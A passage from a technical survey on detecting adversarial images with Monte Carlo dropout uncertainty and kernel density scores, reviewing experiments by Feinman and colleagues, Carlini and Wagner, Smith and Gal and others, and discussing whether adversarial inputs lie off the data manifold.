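Smith and Gal, like Feinman and colleagues, assume that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, where the training data barely constrain the network. If so, a detector should respond to epistemic uncertainty but not to ambiguity in natural images. Predictive entropy increases with both, so it produces false alarms on ambiguous natural images.

They tested this reasoning by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first averaged the pixels, which produces images unlike anything in the training data. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, called its latent code, and reconstructs the image from them. Averaging two codes and decoding the result gives an image that still resembles a digit, though it may be unclear which one. Predictive entropy rose along both kinds of blend wherever the class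 was ambiguous. Mutual information rose for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant for the decoded ones. They found the same difference in the halfway blends of 3,000 randomly chosen test images of different classes.

These blends are not adversarial inputs, and no attacker tried to make the network confident about them. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that makes the average prediction confident also limits the mutual information. If a two-class network gives the wrong class an average probability of 99.9%, the mutual information is at most 0.008, compared with a maximum of 0.69. Attacks that raise the probability of a wrong class tend to do this even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

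### Where dropout is wrongly confident

To see where dropout uncertainty is high, Smith and Gal compressed MNIST images to two numbers each, so that every image became a point on a plane. They decoded points from all over the plane, including areas with no training images, and measured the network's uncertainty about each decoded image. Predictive entropy was high along the borders between classes, but mutual information was low there, as it should be for images that resemble real digits.

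Further from the data, the map had "holes" where the network was very confident about images that were essentially nonsense. For example, it confidently labeled one shapeless image a 2. Large areas far from the training data also had high predictive entropy but low mutual information. An attacker who finds such an area can leave the manifold without raising the score.

Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout's crude approximation of the posterior. The posterior may have many separate peaks, each for a different kind of network that fits the data well, while a single dropout network covers only the area around one peak. They proposed training several dropout networks from different random starting weights and pooling all their runs. Even a small ensemble removed some of the holes on the map.

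Smith and Gal point out that the ensemble would represent the posterior only if the posterior had many peaks of about equal weight and training reached each of them about equally often. They judged the improvement by looking at the map and did not test the ensemble against attacks.

### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Smith and Gal then tested larger photographs. They retrained the final part of a ResNet, a deep image classifier already trained on ImageNet, to tell cats from dogs. They applied dropout only to this part and ran each image through it 20 times. The negatives were clean test images and images with Gaussian noise.

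They used FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives the ROC-AUC of mutual information and predictive entropy against attacks on the dropout network. The last two columns show how often each attack changed the label, with dropout on and off at test time.

| Attack | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Success, dropout on | Success, dropout off |
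|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 5 | 73% | 7% | 90% | 76% |
| BIM, ε = 10 | 71% | 7% | 92% | 75% |
| MIM, ε = 5 | 66% | 5% | 92% | 74% |
| MIM, ε = 10 | 66% | 5% | 91% | 76% |
| FGSM, ε = 5 | 56% | 43% | 56% | 52% |
| FGSM, ε = 10 | 53% | 48% | 55% | 49% |

Mutual information detected BIM and MIM attacks moderately well, but FGSM attacks hardly better than chance. When Smith and Gal counted only the attacks that changed the label, its ROC-AUC on FGSM inputs fell to 50% and 49%.

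They conclude that only mutual information was useful here. But a ROC-AUC of 5% is also informative, because it means the network was almost always more confident about the adversarial images than about the others. A detector that flagged unusually low entropy would have scored 93% to 95% on BIM and MIM. An attacker could easily evade this detector by stopping as soon as the confidence reached a normal level. Still, the result shows that the ranking of the measures in this experiment depends on how far the attacks push the network's confidence.

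Smith and Gal also write that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. But in their own experiment with cats and dogs, every attack succeeded more often with dropout on. Dropout also lowered the classifier's accuracy on this task, possibly because the dropout rate was high and only some of the ResNet's features help to distinguish cats from dogs. This network may therefore not be typical.

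### Do the runs sample a posterior at all?

Several researchers reject the Bayesian interpretation. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the distribution of a dropout network's predictions stays the same if every training example appears twice, or a thousand times. This is because duplicating the data changes neither the average loss, which training minimises, nor the dropout rate.

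A posterior should narrow as observations accumulate. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14 after 5 heads in 10 tosses and 0.016 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. A network with a fixed dropout rate cannot distinguish these two cases.

Osband and colleagues admit that their lemma is "somewhat contrived". They also keep weight decay fixed, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the appropriate weight decay shrinks as the training set grows. The main objection still holds after correcting for this, because a fixed dropout rate switches off the same share of units however much data there is.

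Gal, Hron and Kendall (*Concrete Dropout*, 2017) had already accepted that the dropout rate has to depend on the data. They treat the rate as part of $q$ and tune it during training, using switches with values between 0 and 1 so that the loss has a gradient with respect to the rate. Their loss pulls the rate towards 0.5, especially in large networks, while more data pull it towards 0. On artificial data, the rates in the hidden layers fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. On MNIST, the rates in the first two layers converged to zero as the training set grew, and the network reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as a hand-tuned one.

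This partly answers the objection. Osband and colleagues reply that tuning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but does not guarantee how quickly it improves or how close it comes to exact inference. Tuning may also make attacks harder to detect. A layer with a dropout rate of zero adds no variation between runs, so a rate that represents the posterior well may leave less disagreement between runs for a detector to use.

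Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of $q$. If dropout acts on $P$ weights, each either keeps its learned value or becomes zero, so $q$ consists of at most $2^P$ separate points. They fitted a model with 10 weights, whose posterior they could calculate exactly, to data from a known function. The true model was not among dropout's 1,024 possible models, so dropout gave it zero probability. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout approximation was infinite, whereas several Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

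The trained weights also fix the arrangement of the points, because every other point is a copy of those weights with some set to zero. A dropout distribution therefore has many peaks even when the true posterior has only one. Gal and Ghahramani presented the many peaks as a property of their approximation, but Le Folgoc and colleagues argue that the peaks reflect neither the data nor the model.

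Le Folgoc and colleagues also interpret dropout as a different Bayesian model, whose prior makes many weights likely to be zero. Gal had proposed a similar interpretation in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), which relates dropout to a "spike and slab" prior, where each weight has some chance of being exactly zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues do not think this justifies the method, because ordinary dropout sets weights to zero at random, at a preset rate, and does not learn from the data which weights should be zero. *Concrete Dropout* only partly addresses this objection, because it learns a single rate for a whole layer.

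The zero probability is a serious problem if the goal is an accurate posterior, but less so for a detector, which needs only a spread that is usually larger for adversarial inputs than for others. Any finite collection of networks has the same problem, including an ensemble of separately trained ones. The objection about the arrangement of the points matters more. In the example with inputs A and B, the spread depends only on the contributions of the units and the dropout rate, so it need not be large wherever training data are scarce.

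### Calibration and the dropout rate

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that Monte Carlo dropout is often poorly calibrated, largely because its results depend heavily on the dropout rate.

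One study added a penalty on predictive entropy to the training loss and used three search algorithms to choose settings such as the dropout rate and the number of units. On an artificial data set of two noisy circles, the best algorithm reduced the calibration error from 7.2% to 3.4% at the lowest noise level and from 9.5% to 4.5% at the highest, where another algorithm only reached 8.2%. Because the loss and several settings changed together, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the dropout rate.

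*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues, 2026) also uses repeated dropout runs but summarises them differently. It compares the variance of the predicted class's probability with the largest variance possible for its mean, so a small variation counts for more when the average prediction is confident. On MNIST, the median uncertainty was 0.33 for test digits and 19.19 for pictures of clothing. It was only 0.53 for digits with so much noise that accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing. The paper calls the estimates well calibrated but reports no calibration error, and the low uncertainty on noisy digits makes that claim hard to accept.

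The best dropout rate also varies between tasks. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) found the highest accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, with dropout in many layers. Feinman and colleagues used 50% in their MNIST network. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, advises higher rates for larger networks. This evidence concerns accuracy or the general quality of the uncertainty estimates, and the best rate for detecting attacks could differ.

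Gal and Ghahramani had found the dropout rate less important. In their carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks trained with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 ended up with almost the same uncertainty. But the two rates were close, and training could adapt each network's weights to its rate.

Changing the rate only at test time has a much larger effect. In *Characterizing Monte Carlo Dropout to Quantify Uncertainty in Trained Neural Networks*, Luna, Luna and Figueiredo trained one network with a dropout rate of 0.5 to predict Californian house prices, then varied the rate at test time. For one test case, the standard deviation of the predictions rose from about $9,600 at a rate of 0.1 to $120,000 at 0.8. Among four selected cases, the 95% intervals contained the true price in none at a rate of 0.1, two at 0.5 and all four at 0.7.

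Changing the dropout rate can change which of two inputs looks more suspicious. In Luna and colleagues' network, another of the four cases had a standard deviation of $24,600 at a rate of 0.1, more than twice that of the first. At 0.8, its standard deviation was $73,700, well below the first case's $120,000. If a higher rate multiplied every uncertainty by the same factor, a detector could adjust its threshold and perform exactly as before, but no adjustment can correct for a change in the order of the inputs.

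## How well do the two scores catch attacks that ignore them?

The easiest test for a detector is an attack designed without knowledge of it. Feinman and colleagues ran this test on three data sets with their two scores combined. Carlini and Wagner repeated it later in 2017 with other networks and a different version of the C&W attack, and the density score failed on CIFAR-10.

### The 2017 experiment

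Feinman and colleagues trained one network for each of the three data sets. Two used LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits, and all three had a dropout rate of 0.5 in the last few layers.

| Data set | Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| SVHN | LeNet with one extra layer | 92.2% | 79.2% |

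They call these accuracies near state-of-the-art. That is generous for CIFAR-10, where Carlini and Wagner put the best results of the time at 95%.

The attacks were FGSM, BIM, JSMA and the $L_0$ version of C&W, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. Feinman and colleagues attacked only test images that the network had labelled correctly. They ran BIM-A, which stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-B, which continues well past the decision boundary for a fixed number of steps (50 in their released code, *detecting adversarial samples*). On CIFAR-10 each step moves a pixel by 0.005 and its total change may not exceed 0.05, so ten steps in one direction already reach the limit. Accuracy fell to about 7% or less under every attack, and to below 1% under both versions of BIM.

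Each adversarial image had a noisy counterpart with a perturbation of matching size. For FGSM and BIM, this was Gaussian noise with the same average $L_2$ length as the attack's perturbation. JSMA and C&W push pixels to their minimum or maximum value, so the noisy counterparts for these attacks had an equal number of pixels flipped at random. The clean and noisy images together formed the negatives.

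With equal numbers of clean and noisy images as negatives, the ROC-AUC is the average of the ROC-AUCs against each type. A ROC-AUC of 85% could mean 95% against clean images and 75% against noisy ones, or the reverse, and the paper gives only the combined figure. The network also misclassifies some of the noisy images, about a fifth of them on SVHN. Flagging one of these lowers the ROC-AUC, although an operator might want it flagged.

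To combine the scores, Feinman and colleagues first standardised each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that an input is adversarial as

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_d z_d + w_u z_u)}},$$

where $z_d$ is the standardised density score, $z_u$ is the standardised dropout uncertainty, and the three weights come from labelled examples. The table gives the average $L_2$ distortion of each attack and the ROC-AUC of the combined detector.

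| Attack | MNIST distortion | MNIST ROC-AUC | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 ROC-AUC | SVHN distortion | SVHN ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.22 | 90.57% | 2.74 | 72.23% | 7.08 | 89.04% |
| BIM-A | 2.62 | 97.23% | 0.48 | 81.05% | 0.83 | 82.12% |
| BIM-B | 5.37 | 82.06% | 2.14 | 95.41% | 6.56 | 99.91% |
| JSMA | 5.00 | 98.13% | 3.45 | 91.52% | 2.96 | 91.34% |
| C&W | 4.71 | 97.94% | 2.70 | 92.17% | 2.37 | 92.82% |
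| Overall | – | 92.59% | – | 85.54% | – | 90.20% |

At an overall figure of 85.54%, the detector ranks about one pair in seven in the wrong order. More distortion did not reliably make an attack easier to catch. On CIFAR-10, the detector did worst on FGSM, the crudest attack, even though FGSM changed the images almost six times as much as BIM-A. BIM-B was the hardest attack to detect on MNIST and the easiest on the other two data sets.

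The paper plots ROC curves but does not state how many attacks the detector catches at a fixed false positive rate, so the detector's value to an operator is hard to judge. The overall figures are also hard to reproduce, because the code repository *detecting adversarial samples* implements neither the C&W attack nor the detector for all attacks together. The repository does give the bandwidths missing from the paper: 1.20 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.00 for SVHN. Its kernel has an extra factor of 2, so these correspond to 1.70, 0.37 and 1.41 in the kernel given earlier.

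### Why the scores work better together

Feinman and colleagues also compared each adversarial image with its original. The table shows how often dropout uncertainty rose and how often density fell.

| Attack | MNIST, uncertainty rose | MNIST, density fell | CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10, density fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
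| BIM-B | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

The two scores move together for most attacks, so it is not obvious that a detector needs both. The exception is BIM-B on CIFAR-10, where uncertainty rose for only 4.0% of the images. A detector that relied on high uncertainty would have missed most of them. Density fell for 98.8% of the images, and the combined detector reached 95.41%.

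The likely reason is that BIM-B keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. The wrong class's lead grows until almost every dropout run predicts that class, and the variance between runs disappears. The activations also keep moving and overshoot the wrong class's training examples, like the input at (3,3) in the earlier worked example. BIM-A stops at the boundary, where some dropout runs still predict the original class, and uncertainty was slightly more reliable than density for this attack.

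Suppose the regression has learned $w_0 = -2$ and $w_d = w_u = 1$. A typical natural image with $z_d = 0$ and $z_u = -0.5$ gets an 8% probability of being adversarial. An image at the boundary, with ordinary density but $z_u = 4$, gets 88%. An image like those from BIM-B, with $z_d = 4$ and $z_u = -0.5$, gets 82%. The last image's low uncertainty reduces its probability only slightly. Dropout variance cannot fall below zero, so if most natural images are already close to zero, an attacker gains little by removing all the variance. The density score has no such limit, so a very low density can outweigh the low uncertainty.

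The paper's ROC curves show the combined detector outperforming either score alone, but the paper doesn't report ROC-AUCs for the single scores, so the size of the gain is unclear. The combined detector was less effective against BIM-B on MNIST, where adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts in only 35.6% of cases and the ROC-AUC was 82.06%.

Dropout can miss ordinary mistakes in the same way. *SECURE-AI* (2026) reports a test of Monte Carlo dropout, with 20 runs per recording, on a network that recognises coughs. Predictive entropy was lower for wrong predictions (0.451) than for correct ones (0.571). Keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points on one data set, when it should have raised it. Many of the errors were stable, meaning that the runs gave the same wrong answer. These errors arose without an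 attack, and an attacker can produce the same kind deliberately with a long attack such as BIM-B.

### Is the detector "oblivious to the attack algorithm"?

Feinman and colleagues describe their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". They contrast it with a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a second network trained on adversarial images, and object that nobody knows how well its training attacks cover all possible attacks.

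The two scores fit the description because both come from the classifier and its training data, and an operator can set a threshold for either using natural images alone. The combined detector doesn't fit it, because its regression needs adversarial examples to learn its weights. Feinman and colleagues generated these examples with all four attacks and then tested the detector on the same four. Their objection to Metzen and colleagues therefore also applies to their own regression, though less strongly, since it learns only three numbers and can memorise little detail about an attack.

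The results give some idea of how much the regression weights depend on the attack. The code fits a separate regression for each attack. If the paper's figures for each attack were produced the same way, their average shows how well the method works when it is trained on the attack it has to detect. The overall figures are only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points below this average, so one set of weights seems to work nearly as well as separate ones. The comparison is rough because each attack comes with its own noisy negatives. Feinman and colleagues did not test the more important case, where the regression has to detect an attack it was not trained on.

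In 2018, Lee and colleagues tested a similar detector, which combines density with the largest softmax probability instead of dropout uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, a regression fitted to BIM inputs detected BIM with a ROC-AUC of 96.80% on one network and 82.28% on another. When they fitted it to FGSM inputs only, its ROC-AUC on BIM fell to 3.10% and 16.16%. On the first network, it then scored the BIM input as less suspicious than the natural image in about 97% of random pairs.

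A plausible explanation is that the regression learned from FGSM to associate low confidence with attacks, while BIM produces high confidence. Dropout variance also falls when confidence is very high, so the original detector has the same weakness in principle. On SVHN, however, one of the networks in the same experiment detected BIM about equally well whichever attack the regression was trained on.

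### Carlini and Wagner's retest

Carlini and Wagner tested the two scores separately against their own attack. They consider FGSM and JSMA too weak to show that a defence works.

The density score detected their adversarial inputs on MNIST, though they give no detection rate. It failed on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals, so the score was more likely to flag the natural image than the altered one. They conclude that the density defence cannot work on CIFAR-10.

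Dropout uncertainty did better than kernel density. With 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA inputs on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%. Against the C&W attack, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner do not state the false positive rate for the C&W figures, which makes them hard to judge, since a 95% detection rate is much less impressive at a false positive rate of 20% than at 1%.

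The density results are hard to reconcile with those of Feinman and colleagues, who found that their C&W attack lowered the density of 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Feinman and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | LeNet, 98.7% accurate | another convolutional network, 99.4% accurate |
| CIFAR-10 network | 12-layer network, 82.6% accurate | ResNet, 91.5% accurate |
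| C&W attack | $L_0$ version | $L_2$ version, targeted |
| Average $L_2$ distortion, MNIST | 4.71 | 2.05 |
| Average $L_2$ distortion, CIFAR-10 | 2.70 | 0.169 |
| Dropout runs | 50 | 30 |

Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so any explanation is an inference. The most obvious candidate is distortion, which was 16 times smaller in the retest on CIFAR-10 and may have left the activations closer to natural ones. Distortion alone seems unlikely to explain why density often rose instead of reliably falling, because BIM-A used a distortion of only 0.48 and density still fell for 76.4% of its images.

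The network probably matters too, because a ResNet may arrange the classes differently in its last hidden layer. *Detecting adversarial samples* warns users to choose the bandwidth again if they change the network, but Carlini and Wagner do not report the bandwidth they used. The missing minus sign in their printed formula is a less likely cause, because the same score worked on MNIST.

To explain the difference between the data sets, they point to earlier work in which a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel resisted adversarial inputs on MNIST. They consider that classifier essentially identical to the density score. This explains why density might do well on MNIST, but not why Feinman and colleagues also had success with it on CIFAR-10.

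The dropout results are easier to understand. If one of 30 runs switches completely from one class to another, the variance is $2 \times \frac{1}{30} \times \frac{29}{30}$, or about 0.064, which is already three times the threshold. An attack that minimises distortion tends to stop just across the decision boundary, where leaving out a few units can easily restore the original label. The inputs in the retest were probably like this, because Carlini and Wagner elsewhere describe adversarial inputs with the same average distortion of 2.05 as low-confidence. An attack that required the wrong class to have a larger lead over the others would probably be harder to catch with dropout, as BIM-B was on CIFAR-10. An attacker could want that larger lead without knowing about the detector, because higher confidence also helps adversarial inputs transfer to other networks.

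A test on one network isn't enough to support the conclusion "cannot work on CIFAR." For security, though, the retest matters more than the original result, because attackers choose the attack and can easily evade a detector that catches only the more heavily altered images. Carlini and Wagner did not test the combined detector, which might have caught this particular attack, with density detecting it on MNIST and dropout on CIFAR-10.

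*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* later retested the combination on a wider range of attacks. On the colour data sets, the combination detected BIM and the $L_\infty$ version of PGD well, but its performance on most other attacks was moderate or poor.

### Printed patches

Attackers cannot always edit the pixels that reach a network, but they may be able to place an object in front of the camera. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches that make a network detect objects that are not there. Twenty volunteers took the photographs in public places, from various distances and angles. The patches are about 25 centimetres across and brightly coloured, so they are easy to notice.

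Braunegg and colleagues adapted both scores to Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in a photograph. They estimated density separately for each class, using the activations just before the network assigns a label. For uncertainty, they applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 to the same layer and measured how much the predicted class varied. They fitted the logistic regression on photographs of six patches and tested it on photographs of the other 54.

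In the test photographs, the network reported 4,428 objects with a confidence above 0.3, and patches had caused 273 of them. Density, uncertainty and the combination all separated these false objects from the rest, but combining the scores was "only marginally beneficial over uncertainty alone". Braunegg and colleagues suggest that uncertainty did so well because the activations may have been close to a decision boundary, since many patches produced an object of a different class from the one the attacker wanted. If so, the patches resembled BIM-A more than BIM-B, and density could add little to uncertainty.

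The results appear only as ROC curves, without the areas under them. Even a detector with a good curve would raise many false alarms here, because patches caused only 6% of the reported objects. At a false positive rate of 10%, it would flag about 415 objects not caused by patches, which is more than the total number that were. Some of those 415 would be ordinary mistakes by the network, which Braunegg and colleagues could not separate from correct predictions. They also had too few examples to set a threshold for each class, since only four classes had at least ten objects caused by patches.

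The attacker in this test was at a disadvantage. The patches were made to fool three other networks, so they worked on this one only through transfer, and no patch was designed to evade either score.

### Landmine images and LiDAR

Two studies from 2025 use dropout uncertainty without the density score. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues trained a ResNet to classify simulated images of landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets. They used a dropout rate of 0.1 and ran each image through the network 100 times.

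Their evidence on attacks comes from a single image. The clean version had an uncertainty of 0.222, which rose to between 0.278 and 0.555 in three FGSM versions and to 2.454 and 5.614 in two PGD versions. All five attacks changed the label. But one noisy image that the network classified correctly had an uncertainty of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to catch the FGSM versions would also flag this harmless image.

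These numbers cannot be the dropout uncertainty that Feinman and colleagues used, because the variance of the probabilities, summed over four classes, is at most 0.75. Lekhak and colleagues may have measured the variance of the logits, which has no upper limit. A strong attack can drive the logits up and spread them further apart between runs, even while every run gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. The large increase under PGD may therefore be weak evidence of how the original score would respond.

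The test set contained 248 images, but the study reports no threshold, ROC curve or detection rate for them. Lekhak and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the method may not catch every kind of attack.

*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Its network uses a LiDAR scan to map which areas around a vehicle the sensor can see. An attacker can add false points to the scan, up to 150 in the experiments. Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues apply Monte Carlo dropout to each cell of the map and propose raising an alarm where the variation exceeds a threshold.

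This study used much more data, including 2,000 simulated test scans and more than 6,000 scans recorded on real roads for validation. A network trained only on normal scans became visibly less certain when the scans contained false points. But the study shows this only in example maps, and its detailed figures measure how accurately the network maps the visible area, not how often the alarm would be right. The false points were also scattered or clustered without using the network's gradient, so they were closer to unusual data than to inputs optimised to fool the network.

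Hallyburton and colleagues argue that simple filters for false points would not stop an attacker who adapts to them. They did not test such an attacker against the dropout alarm, and Lekhak and colleagues did not test one either.

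## Do adversarial inputs lie outside the data distribution?

Feinman and colleagues chose both scores because they assumed that adversarial inputs do not lie on the data manifold. Their argument has three steps:

1. Natural images lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels.
2. Moving along this manifold changes an image in a meaningful way. Earlier work had turned images of one class into images of another by following the manifold.
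3. An adversarial change is not meaningful, because people still give the image its original label. It must therefore push the image off the manifold.

The second step is weak because not every movement along the manifold changes what an image shows. Some only tilt a digit or thicken its strokes. The network may mislabel the tilted digit even though it is still a natural image. Such errors also occur without any attack. For example, Feinman and colleagues' MNIST network mislabelled 1.3% of clean test digits, all of which came from the data distribution.

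### Three different claims

The statement that adversarial inputs lie outside the data distribution can mean several things:

- In pixel space, no natural image has nearly the same pixel values.
- In activation space, no natural image produces nearly the same activations.
- For the predicted class, few natural images of that class produce similar activations.

An input can be off the data manifold in pixel space, off it in the network's activation space, or unusual for its predicted class, and none of these guarantees the others. Faint speckles on the black background of a digit take the image off the manifold in pixel space, but the network's activations may still be ordinary. A genuine but oddly written 3 that the network classifies as an 8 is natural in both spaces, but it may be very unusual for an 8. The density score tests only whether an input is unusual for its predicted class, so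 evidence about pixels supports that claim indirectly at best.

### Most attacks leave the manifold in pixel space

To measure an image's distance from a manifold, researchers need to know where the manifold is. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore built a data set, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter at random, so six numbers describe any version of a given letter in a given typeface. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and searched for the version of the letter closest to each adversarial image.

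The closest version was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the distortion, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. The same happened on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where each image's 50 nearest neighbours served as an approximation of the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues explain the right angle with the gradient. If training has made the expected loss $g$ almost constant along the manifold, then for any nearby point $x'$ on it,

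$$0 = g(x') - g(x) \approx \nabla g(x)^{\top}(x'-x).$$

The gradient is thus perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient moves straight off it.

Random noise also leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle. These images have 784 pixels, so a random direction has on average only 6/784, or 0.8%, of its squared length in any given six dimensions. The experiment supports the claim about pixel space but doesn't distinguish an attack from harmless noise.

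A detector also cannot use this measurement, because the measurement requires both the original image and the altered one, and a detector receives only one image. Stutz and colleagues point out this requirement for their EMNIST method.

### Adversarial inputs on the manifold

An attacker can also search for errors without leaving the manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using two classes of points on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points.

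"Adversarial Spheres" used PGD to attack a network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart, rescaling the point after every step so that it stayed on its sphere. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so the perturbed point was as probable as any natural input. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

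Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be this close unless the network is almost perfect. If a model classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10. For one error in 10 million, it gives only 0.23. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Even if all the errors formed a single cap around a pole, the cap would reach almost to the equator and so lie near most points.

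"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that nothing "special" marks adversarial inputs as a class in its data set of two concentric spheres. A detector that looks only for points off the spheres would therefore miss them. A detector that also uses the predicted class could do better, because a point of radius 1 that the network assigns to the outer sphere must be misclassified. But a detector that could tell the spheres apart by radius could replace the classifier.

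A kernel density estimate might not detect that a point has the wrong radius for its predicted class. In 500 dimensions, two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a random inner point and a random outer point are only about 1.64 apart. With a bandwidth of 1, an inner point misclassified as outer would therefore have about twice the density under the outer class that a real outer point has. The estimate would detect the opposite error, where the network assigns an outer point to the inner sphere. This calculation uses the raw coordinates, and the points could be arranged differently in a network's activation space.

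The spheres are an extreme case in other ways too. They have 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, unlike the low-dimensional manifold that Feinman and colleagues had in mind. *Distance Learner* (2022) used spheres with far fewer dimensions than the space around them and still found adversarial inputs. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiments, the attack found no errors when the space had 90 dimensions or fewer, though it may have missed some.

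The theorem also explains little about why MNIST networks fail. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with an error rate of 0.7% whose nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. They also constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST at an average distance of 6.59, so the geometry of the digits would allow errors to be much further away than they are.

Stutz and colleagues provide more realistic evidence. Their on-manifold attack changes the numbers from which a generator produces an image, instead of changing the pixels directly. If $z$ is the code of the original image and $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator, the attack solves

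$$\max_{\zeta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3,$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. For FONTS, the generator is the exact procedure that produced the letters. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces), they trained a separate generator for each class, so that the altered image would keep its true label.

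The attack found adversarial inputs on all four data sets, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. It made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Only the FONTS images are certain to lie on the manifold, because the trained generators are imperfect and most of the altered faces looked unrealistic.

On-manifold adversarial inputs behaved much like ordinary errors. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. More training data therefore reduces errors on the manifold without protecting against attacks that leave it.

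An attacker who has to keep the distortion small has less room for on-manifold changes, because even shifting a stroke by one pixel produces a large $L_2$ distance. The attacks that Feinman and colleagues wanted to catch therefore do usually leave the manifold in pixel space, which limits how far the evidence counts against the density score. This does not establish whether the network's activations still show the departure.

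### When unfamiliar images produce familiar activations

A network can map an unfamiliar input to the same activations as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. Suppose that all training inputs have the form $(x_1, 0)$ and that the network's only feature is $\phi(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The input $(1, 50)$ is far from the training data, but it has the same activation as $(1, 0)$. No score computed from $\phi$ can distinguish them, however good the density estimate is.

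van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show this with two clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives feature collapse as a reason why distance and density in activation space may fail to measure epistemic uncertainty.

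van Amersfoort and colleagues studied deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features. Its training loss actively encourages collapse, because it includes the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix, apart from a noise term. For two inputs with similarity $k$, the determinant is $1-k^2$, which falls to zero as their features merge. An ordinary classifier has no such term, but its loss doesn't reward it for keeping unfamiliar inputs separate either.

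Their remedy is to make the network roughly preserve distances:

$$K_L\, d(x_1,x_2) \le d\big(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1,x_2).$$

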